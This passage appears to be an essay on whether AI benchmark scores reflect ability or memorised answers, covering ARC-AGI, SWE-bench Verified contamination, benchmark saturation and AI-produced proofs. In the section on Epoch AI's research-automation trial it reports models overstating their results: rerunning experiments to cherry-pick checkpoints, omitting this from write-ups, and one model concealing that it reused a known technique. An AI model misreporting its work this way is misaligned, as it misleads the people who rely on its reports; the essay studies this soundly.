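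Four teams passed it. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, placed first with 91.25% in the results released on 4 December 2026. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but that contest's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

One reason for the jump is that entrants could run much larger models. The 2025 winners used one with 4 billion parameters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes compressing an open model with 176 billion parameters to fit the contest's limits. On ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model independently wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another agent inspected and revised their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agent tried a few actions at a time and kept files of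 the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and scripts it could reuse. It scored 75.56% in nine hours on a single graphics processor.

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it will focus on tasks that require a new idea.

### What explains the rise from under 1% to 100%?

Recall of known games can't explain the scores. The semi-private games were not on the web, and the designers had checked them against existing video games. When the foundation tests a commercial model, the games pass through the developer's servers, which creates a small risk of a leak. That risk does not apply to the fully private games, on which an offline system scored 72.56%. ARC Prize also says that entrants cannot memorise its hidden games.

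Practice on similar games is harder to exclude. A developer can have a model invent thousands of tasks in the style of a test, solve them and learn from the solutions that a program verifies. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the two earlier versions, whether on purpose or not. As evidence, it cites a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The model received the grids as plain numbers, and the prompt did not mention the test's name or any colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

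Practice can also greatly improve a system's results even if it has little general knowledge. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A model that small has little room for knowledge of the world, so most of its skill probably came from training on similar puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 designers tried to limit the value of practice by making the private games unlike the public ones, but every game still has the same grid, few controls and sequence of levels. Only OpenAI knows whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on similar games.

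The table shows that better memory matters, but it cannot explain all of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with both memory settings on, while the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the harder semi-private games without them.

That leaves a general method for working out rules. The foundation observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Zeng and colleagues' harness and Frieder's files contain instructions for much the same procedure: guess a rule, predict what the next action will do, and revise the guess if the prediction fails. Scientific and programming texts are full of this procedure, so it counts as known material even when the game is new. ARC-AGI-3 also suits it, because the player immediately sees the result of every action and can tell when a level is complete.

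I think memory accounts for most of the difference between two runs of one model, and that the improvement from Sol to Astra comes from both general skill and practice, in proportions that outsiders can't determine. A game with a different interface, which developers first saw on the day of the test, would help separate the two, because success at it would be hard to attribute to practice.

### When the difficulty comes from an opponent

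Chess has not become easier in the way that Pokémon has, because a stronger player can always face a stronger opponent. Players' strength in such games is usually expressed as an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the formula predicts that the stronger player will take this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 76%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. After each game, the player who did better than the formula predicted gains points and the other loses them. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same. A rating therefore describes a player's strength only relative to the other players in the pool.

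In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 by four games to none in the final of a chess tournament between language models. The result showed that o3 was the better player of the two, but an ordinary chess program on a phone would have beaten both.

The pool also has to contain suitable opponents. A player with an 800-point lead is expected to take 99% of the points, so a series of wins no longer shows how far ahead that player is. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals around the start of 2017. Later that year, its successor AlphaGo Zero beat it in 89 games out of 100, a difference that the games against people could not have revealed.

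Tests against opponents also have limits. If a game is simple enough, both sides eventually play it perfectly. Researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play in draughts, on the standard 64-square board, leads to a draw. Top chess programs now draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer championships make them start from positions that favour one side. A program can also have a high rating despite a specific weakness. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional, in 14 games out of 15, using a plan that researchers had found by training another program to play against it. KataGo's rating accurately reflected its results against its usual opponents, but none of them had played that way.

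### Capture-the-flag contests

Capture-the-flag contests are computer security competitions. In the usual online format, organisers publish a set of tasks, each hiding a short piece of text called a flag. A team that solves a task submits the flag to a server, which awards points. As in puzzle hunts, success depends on wide knowledge and on recognising familiar tricks when they are disguised. Students have long used the scoreboards to compare themselves with others, and employers have treated a high rank as evidence of skill.

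Language models are well suited to these contests, partly because participants have published solutions to thousands of past tasks and the server confirms a correct flag at once. In 2025, Palisade Research, a research group, helped open two large online contests to AI teams. The best AI entries, which used models far weaker than today's, finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one contest and in the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other.

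Open security contests still rank teams, but a high place may now reflect a better model or a larger budget for running it as much as knowledge of security. Beginners suffer most, because an AI agent takes only minutes to finish the easy tasks that used to separate one beginner from another, and tasks too hard for the agent will also be too hard for most students.

Some organisers have responded by banning AI. A ban is difficult to enforce online because a flag is the same string of characters whether a person or a model found it. Organisers can ask the winners to explain their solutions, though a model can help write the explanations too. They also have to decide what counts as AI when ordinary programming software includes it.

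Finals held in person are easier to police, since organisers can watch the players and control the network. DEF CON, the security conference with the best-known contest, already worked this way, with teams qualifying online and finalists meeting in Las Vegas. But travel is expensive and places are few, and if teams can use AI undetected in the qualifying round, those that do may take places from stronger teams.

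Other contests change the format. In an attack-and-defence event, each team defends its own copy of the same software while trying to break into the others', so the difficulty depends partly on the opponents and increases as they improve. But if AI is allowed, the contest ranks combinations of people and machines. Separate divisions for people and for AI-assisted teams allow people to be ranked on their own, provided organisers can keep AI out of the human division. Chess has had a similar arrangement for decades, with anti-cheating rules for human tournaments and separate championships for programs.

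## Do high scores show ability or memory of the answers?

A model that finds the flag in a capture-the-flag task may have worked out the attack or remembered a published write-up. The same doubt applies to any test that draws on public material. A system can answer correctly by recalling the exact item, recalling a similar one, applying a general method to a new case, or finding a method that nobody has written down. Most people would call only the last two ability, but all four get the same score.

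### One riddle in three versions

In an old riddle, a snail at the bottom of a 10-metre well climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 metres each night. On which day does it get out? The answer is day 8, because after seven nights the snail is 7 metres up and the next climb takes it out. Day 10 is a tempting wrong answer because the snail gains one metre every 24 hours. Books and websites have printed this riddle with its answer many times, so a model could reply "8" without calculating anything.

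Now suppose a lizard in a 20-metre well climbs 5 metres each day and slips back 3 metres each night. It gets out on day 9. A model that had memorised only the number 8 would fail here, but one trained on many such riddles could still use a recipe: subtract one day's climb from the depth, divide by the net daily gain, round up and add one.

A third version uses the snail and the original numbers again but adds a ledge 4 metres up. If the snail ends a day on the ledge, it doesn't slip that night. The recipe still gives 8 days. Following the snail day by day gives 6, because it reaches the ledge on day 2 and starts day 3 at 4 metres instead of 2.

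A model that answers 8 to the ledge version has given the correct answer to a different riddle, which is strong evidence of memory. An answer of 6 is weaker evidence of reasoning, because someone may have published a riddle with a ledge too. A running tally of the snail's height solves all three versions, so none of them requires a new method.

Evaluators use different checks for the different ways memory could raise a score. They search for leaked items to detect exact recall, and they rewrite items to detect when a system is recalling the answer to a similar one. A system cannot have memorised items written after its training ended, though it may have seen similar ones. Evaluators can also use unsolved problems, which have no known answer to memorise.

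### How evaluators look for leaks

Contamination means that a system's training data contain test items or their answers. A developer can look for it by searching the training text for long strings of words from the test. This search misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders can't run it because companies rarely publish their training data. Some test authors add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to every file so that developers can find and remove copies. This doesn't work for copies that someone has reposted without the string.

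Outsiders can question the model instead. In a forum discussion of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, one participant gave models the title of a paper on "alignment pretraining" and asked them to guess its authors' surnames. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and others named none of the six. A correct list would have been good evidence that the training text mentioned the paper, but a failure is harder to interpret because a model can learn a finding from a discussion that doesn't list the authors.

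### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a real bug report and the code of a public Python project as it stood before anyone fixed the bug. The model writes a fix, and the evaluators run tests that the model hasn't seen. The projects are public, so anyone can read the original fixes.

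OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company became suspicious after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task, from the website-building toolkit Django, had tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

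OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models for memorization of every task. GPT-5 could see the task and the original fix, and it had 15 turns to vary its questions. Another model graded how much each reply revealed, and a further check looked for cases where GPT-5 had itself revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, reproduced details of both the description and the fix, including line numbers.

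These examples show that the tasks leaked into training data, but OpenAI did not say what share of the 500 each model had memorised. A model that can reproduce a fix might also have been able to write it without having memorised it. OpenAI does report that models were more likely to pass tasks that were in their training data, because this gave them information missing from the task descriptions.

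That information mattered because many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail of the original fix. One set of tests, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

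The audit implies that about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A programmer who had never seen the original fixes therefore could not count on scoring much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Near that limit, remembering the original fixes raises a model's score more than better programming does. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points, while the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the required details, so some of those 6.2 points may not have come from memory.

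The faults also lowered scores, because models lost points for fixes that worked. SWE-bench Verified could therefore overstate a model's skill on leaked tasks and understate it on others, and nobody can work out the model's true skill from its total score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same probing found some leaks there too, but they were rarer and milder, and no model could recite a complete fix.

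### Small changes and repeated attempts

If a model has memorised an item, it should do worse on a rewritten version. The Apple researchers found such a drop when they added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems. *Humanity's First Exam*, from Google DeepMind, applies a related test to current models. Its questions were new, so it cannot detect leaks, but it shows whether a model still succeeds when questions are repeated or slightly changed.

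Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 families of four questions. Within a family, they changed names, the order of clauses or details of a picture while keeping the logic the same. Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score estimates the probability that a model would get 16 answers in a row right, four to each question in the family. For a question with *c* correct answers out of six, the probability that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

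C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 things from *n*. The family's score is the product of these probabilities for its four questions. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family. The question with the mistake gets 5/15, or one third, and the other three get 1, so the whole family scores 33% even though 96% of the answers were right.

This strictness widens the gap between models with similar scores on a single try. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra falls from 97.8% to 92.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5 falls from 91.2% to 63.0%. Refusals account for 4.4 points of the Claude model's loss because the exam counts them as failures.

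A sceptic can fairly argue that a model doesn't really have a skill if it fails once a character is renamed. The exam offers some support for this, because in 8% of wrong answers the model missed a changed detail and either solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. A model might make the same mistake by answering 8 to the ledge riddle.

But wrong answers were uncommon, so these mistakes made up less than 1% of all answers. The rate must be higher among questions that resemble a famous riddle, since other questions, such as how many mugs in a new photograph are steaming, have no memorised answer to repeat. Most failures also had a pattern that memory doesn't explain. For the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on only one question, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. In one family about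 spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. They could evidently do that kind of task, but something about that variant misled them.

The exam also exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because its makers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and the researchers did not ask them to answer any question twice.

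Inconsistency is a serious defect in a system that has to work every time, but it is weak evidence that the system lacks the ability. Almost every model succeeded at least once in almost every family, though with 16 tries some of those successes could easily be lucky guesses. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has the ability, but its users cannot rely on it, which is a modest form of capability overhang.

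### Practising for the test

Training on similar questions can also raise a score even if no test items leak, and it may have helped models with the ARC-AGI puzzles. A search for leaks would find nothing, and the model would probably do well on rewritten items too. This possibility is central to computer scientist Moritz Hardt's criticism of benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

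Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how model rankings on older tests held up even though researchers put the test questions online and competed on them for years. Statistical theory required the questions to be locked away, and ignoring this should have ruined the tests. Models that did better on ImageNet, the main image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, generally did better on other image collections too. The order stayed the same even on ImageNot, which researchers designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible. The scores themselves did not carry over, so an image benchmark could show which of two models was better, but its percentages were a poor guide to how either would do elsewhere.

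Hardt argues that even the rankings of language models are in doubt. ImageNet competitors all trained on the same pictures, whereas each language model learns from its own enormous collection of text, which evaluators can't inspect. He warns that a worse model may outrank a better one just because its training text prepared it better for the test.

Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice before testing it. When researchers did this with 56 language models on MMLU and a set of school arithmetic problems, newer models no longer outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of computation. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), which Hardt co-wrote, found that different benchmarks often rank the same models in contradictory orders, and that equal practice makes the rankings agree.

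This is good evidence that preparation distorted comparisons between those models. It doesn't show that today's frontier models score well because of preparation, and outsiders often can't test this because companies keep the models' parameters private. Hardt's opponents could also cite the experiment. If a little practice brings an older model up to a newer one's level, the older model may already have had most of the ability, which the original test failed to bring out.

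### Questions newer than the model

A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training data ended. The science benchmark *Singularity Gate* relies on this, and estimates when each model's knowledge stops by asking it about dated world events. When adding a newer model, it replaces any item that the model's training data might include with a new one. Researchers got the same protection by giving models linguistics olympiad problems before the contest. Unpublished questions, like those in the physics test TheoPhysEval, also offer it.

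A new exam doesn't necessarily test new ideas, since it will mostly require existing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI used a method newer than the models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a better way to train a language model, without internet access and with 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time for experiments. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper.

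Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method slowed training considerably. After Epoch AI adjusted for time and excluded gains made outside the rules, 15% remained, and that seems to have come from earlier methods Sol could consult. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported more success than they had. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). If a useless method has an even chance of beating the baseline in any one run, at least one of five runs will beat it about 97% of the time. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

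The training data of two newer models probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the trial by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its account didn't mention the technique, although it had searched the supplied code for the name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. The trial supports sceptics who think high scores reflect memory, since a model that remembered a method did better than the models that had to invent one, all of which failed.

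Astra still didn't match the original result, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when given the text of the paper. The task evidently requires careful engineering as well as a good idea, so a model could score low for lack of either. Astra is also newer than Sol, so memory may not be the only reason it did better.

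The trial used a single technique, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Researchers try many ideas that fail and publish few of them, so matching a published success at the first attempt is a high standard that many competent human teams would also miss. The result is good evidence that these two models could not reliably do this kind of research in 2026, but weaker evidence about whether they can ever find something new.

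### Problems nobody had solved

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart. He conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows distinctly faster. The model is unlikely to have memorized the answer, because mathematicians believed the conjecture was true.

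Specialists' reactions are useful here because checking a proof by computer doesn't show whether its ideas are new. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, who called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself. Quanta Magazine called it innovative because the model used ideas from a distant area, and reported that human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

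The ideas were therefore already known, and the discovery was that they applied to this problem. That goes well beyond the lizard riddle, where the model only has to put new numbers into a known method. Nobody had told the model which field to look in, and experts in geometry had not found the answer there in 80 years. Much of human mathematics advances by borrowing from other fields, so it would be odd to treat this as mere recall when a model does it.

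In August, the computer scientist Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems. One concerned "parallel repetition" in quantum games, which the theorist Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen wrote that this batch affected him as earlier announcements had not, because he felt the importance of the problems "in my bones". His reaction is evidence that the problems were hard and that specialists cared about them, but not that the solutions used new methods.

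The clearest testimony that an AI has used a new method concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. According to Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. She knew the existing constructions well enough to recognise a variation on them.

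The Riemann hypothesis is more famous, but its proof is less informative on this point. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and announced the next day that all the steps were valid.

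The proof is correct, but no person has read it through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof might depend on one new idea, or on a vast number of standard steps that no person would have had the patience to assemble. Alpöge also worked on it, and his remark that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" suggests that his contribution mattered more at earlier stages. An AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, may be easier to judge. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) says that experts have worked through it, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

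Some philosophers reject the word "proof" for such work. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Their objection bears on the purpose of mathematics, but the 17 million lines still contain a valid argument that nobody had before, so memory doesn't explain the result.

A fairer objection is that companies usually announce only the problems their models solve. The proofs show that the ability exists, but not how often a model will succeed on a problem somebody else picks. The Washington Post describes First Proof, whose second round of results came out in 2026, as a mathematician-led effort to establish what the technology is good at. Tests like this are better suited than company announcements to measuring a success rate.

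### Which explanation fits which test?

Memory could plausibly explain part of any high score on an old public test, especially the last few points before the ceiling. High scores on new questions in a familiar format are better evidence that the system is applying a known method, often one it has practiced heavily. This is a real ability, but it may help less with problems that look different from the test. A solution to an open problem reflects either an exceptional use of known ideas, which fits the unit-distance result, or a new method, which fits Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof.

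Sceptics are right that many high scores reflect memory of the answers, but these systems can do more than repeat what they have read. The same model can recite a leaked fix for Django in one test and solve a problem with no known answer in another, so evaluators have to determine for each test whether a high score shows ability or memory.

Models made discoveries in mathematics in the same year that they failed Epoch AI's trial. This may be partly because the announced proofs are a selection of successes. Another likely reason is that mathematics gives better feedback. A system working in Lean learns quickly and with certainty whether a step is valid, so it can easily discard thousands of bad ideas. In Epoch AI's trial, each experiment used up scarce computing time and gave a noisy result, which the models then misused. ARC-AGI-3 resembles mathematics in this respect because the player immediately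 sees the effect of every move.

Owen and Bye plan to repeat their trial as models improve. They will need a newer technique each time, because the training data for later models will probably include descriptions of the previous technique.

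## Why does a fixed test stop telling strong systems apart?

As systems improve, they all find more of a fixed test's items easy, and their scores bunch together near the maximum. Keeping the test secret, or writing it after a model's training has ended, stops the model from remembering the answers but doesn't keep the test difficult. Psychologists who design exams encountered the same problem with human test-takers long ago, and AI evaluators have borrowed their mathematics to work out how much they can still learn from a score.

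### What one item reveals

Item response theory places test-takers and questions on the same scale. A system has an ability θ and an item has a difficulty *b*. The chance that the system gets the item right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula for chess, with the item in place of the opponent.

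An item's information about ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the system's chance of answering correctly and *a* is how sharply the item separates systems of similar ability. The standard error of the ability estimate, roughly the size of a typical mistake, is one divided by the square root of the items' total information. When *a* = 1, an item whose difficulty matches the system's ability gives 0.25, while an item three units easier, which the system gets right 95% of the time, gives about 0.045. The standard error is therefore about 0.2 units with a hundred matched items and 0.47 with a hundred easy ones. An evaluator would need about 5.5 times as many easy items to get the same precision.

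By the same arithmetic, two systems with abilities of 3 and 4 would average 95.3 and 98.2 correct answers on 100 items of difficulty 0. The gap of 2.9 has a standard error of 2.5, so the weaker system could quite easily score higher. On 100 items of difficulty 3.5, they would average 37.8 and 62.2, and the gap of 24.5 would be more than three times its standard error.

The ability that best fits a perfect score is infinite, because the higher θ is, the more likely a system is to get every item right. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the theory to safety tests by counting safe responses as correct answers. It avoids infinite estimates by assuming in advance that abilities follow a bell curve, but how far above the test a system with a perfect score is then placed depends on that assumption.

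Items also differ in discrimination, *a*. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* examined eight benchmarks and, on all of them, rejected the simpler model in which every item discriminates equally. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark. Because information depends on the square of *a*, the most discriminating items can be about a hundred times as informative at their own difficulty as the least discriminating. But they also stop being informative sooner as systems improve. With *a* = 2, a matched item gives information of 1.0, four times as much as with *a* = 1, while an item that is three units too easy gives only 0.01.

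*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that a large share of items in language-model benchmarks gave almost no information, especially about the weakest and strongest models. Part of this loss came from treating each item's estimated difficulty as exact. An item that looks far too easy may be harder than estimated, and allowing for this restored much of the apparent information. For fairly strong models, items that ranked as highly informative when difficulty was treated as exact tended to rank low once the uncertainty was included. An evaluator who shortens a test by keeping only the top-ranked items could therefore easily keep the wrong ones.

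A test's designer can choose the ability levels at which it is most precise. A forum post from May 2026, *a benchmark is a sensor*, describes the trade-off for a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test is very precise for systems near that level and nearly useless elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a broad range of ability but has few questions at any one level, so its results are noisier throughout.

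Some widely used benchmarks seem to lack both a range of difficulty and items that discriminate well. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that items were nearly uniform in difficulty in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues. Uniform difficulty alone should produce a peak in a benchmark's information curve, but both curves were low and flat, so the items probably discriminate weakly too. Difficulty and discrimination both varied much more on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI.

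### Counting saturated benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) investigated how common saturation is. They reviewed 61 reports by major AI developers, which together used 190 benchmarks. From these and from heavily cited papers, they selected text-only tests with clear scoring and usable leaderboards, then added some to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages, for a final set of 60 benchmarks.

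In the study that Akhtar and Reuel (2026) describe in their slides, a benchmark is saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and approaching its ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again. Akhtar and Reuel give ARC-AGI-1 as an example of stagnation that a technical breakthrough can end. The definition doesn't include human performance, since models can all do better than people and still differ from one another.

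To measure saturation, they take the gap between the first and fifth scores and divide it by the gap's standard error. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

*S* is 1 when the first and fifth models are tied, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. The paper calls saturation very high from 0.9, high from 0.7, low below 0.3 and very low below 0.01.

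By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. These counts depend on a standard error in which Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items, *n*, with its square root. The usual squared standard error for a score *s* is s(1 − s)/n, and the squared standard error of the gap between two scores is the sum of their squared standard errors.

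Suppose the best model scores 94% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 90%. Using the square root of the item count, 20, as the sample size gives a squared standard error for the gap of (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 20, or 0.0073. The standard error is then 8.6 percentage points. Dividing the 4-point gap by this gives an *R* of 0.47, and *S* is about 0.80, which is high. With the same scores but all 400 items counted, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, *R* rises to 2.09 and *S* falls to about 0.01, which is low.

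### How firm is the figure of 29?

Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice. When they counted every item, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. Counting more items can only lower *S*, so the other 49 must all have moved to a less saturated category, and the number of highly saturated benchmarks would probably be well below 29. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two methods. The study is therefore better evidence of how the benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are highly saturated.

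The paper gives details for five benchmarks, which is enough to recalculate the index with every item counted.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | *S* with √*n* items | *S* with all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
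| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Three of the five benchmarks are highly saturated by the paper's method. When every item counts, only LiveBench stays in that category, and only narrowly. According to the paper, most changes were to a neighbouring category, but MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each fall by three categories.

The threshold of 0.7 also matters. Statisticians usually treat a gap as real if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, where *S* is only 0.02. By that standard, the first and fifth models on Humanity's Last Exam are indistinguishable in the paper's own calculation, even though they were 11.4 points apart and the paper classes the exam as having low saturation. Counting all the items and using the usual standard seems the most sensible way to read these five cases. LiveCodeBench, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam then separate their top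 models, while MATH-500 and LiveBench do not.

The study used the square root because its benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had tiny standard errors and looked much less saturated than the others. But a large test can detect smaller differences. A better argument is that the number of items accounts only for chance in which questions a test includes. Scores also vary with the harness and the prompt, and adding items does not remove that variation. The public leaderboards in the study often used different set-ups, so some allowance for this is reasonable, though nothing suggests that the square root is the right one.

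The usual formula can overstate the noise because it treats the two scores as independent, even though both models answered the same questions. In the 400-item example, the better model made 24 mistakes and the other made 40. Suppose the better model correctly answered every item the other did, plus 16 more. If the two were equally able, the chance that all 16 disagreements would favour the same model is about 1 in 33,000. An evaluator with the individual answers could therefore be confident of a difference that looks marginal from the totals, which are often all that leaderboards publish.

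The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it measures whether the top models are close together but not whether they are near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model has always reached it. LiveBench gets the highest value in the table although its top models score only about 79%, which the paper describes as stagnation. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore become useful again without any change to their items.

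### Does secrecy or better design help?

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant. Even if the 60 benchmarks had been split evenly between these two groups, the difference of about 12 points would have had a standard error of about 13. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that age is one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation, because it still predicted saturation in a regression that considered many properties together.

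The other predictor was size. Benchmarks with more items had lower saturation, partly because the formula for *S* includes the number of items. A larger test therefore gets a lower value even if its top scores are as close together as those of a smaller one. Using more items is still good advice because extra items reduce noise, though very inefficiently if they are all too easy.

The paper claims that private test sets do not prevent saturation. It found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private. If secrecy cut the rate of saturation from 50% to 25%, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of four private benchmarks would be saturated, in which case the comparison would show no benefit. Item response theory supports the claim better than these data do, because a system can score near the maximum on a test it has never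 seen if its ability far exceeds the difficulty of the questions.

Several other expected safeguards showed no clear benefit. Tests that required written answers were about as saturated as those with closed formats such as multiple choice. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks, however, were less saturated than others of similar age, possibly because experts write harder items. ARC-AGI was one of the paper's examples of this resistance to saturation, but GPT-6's scores show that it is no longer resistant.

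Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news. If a test covers a well-defined skill properly, a cluster of scores at the ceiling means that the leading models have mastered that skill. The test's designers have succeeded, even though it can no longer rank those models. Readers make a mistake when they take the cluster to mean that the models are equally able in general.

### Joining many tests into one scale

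Evaluators can avoid depending on any single test by combining tests of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI, where several of them work, publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

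The method uses the item response curve again, with a whole benchmark in place of an item. A model has a capability *C*, and a benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Models that have taken more than one benchmark let us place the tests on a common scale. Suppose model X scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The formula puts X two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard one, so the hard test is three units harder. Model Y took only the hard test and scored 73%, which puts it one unit above that test and four units above the easy one. Model W took only the easy test and scored 50%, so it is level with that test. Y is therefore four units more capable than W, although they have no test in common.

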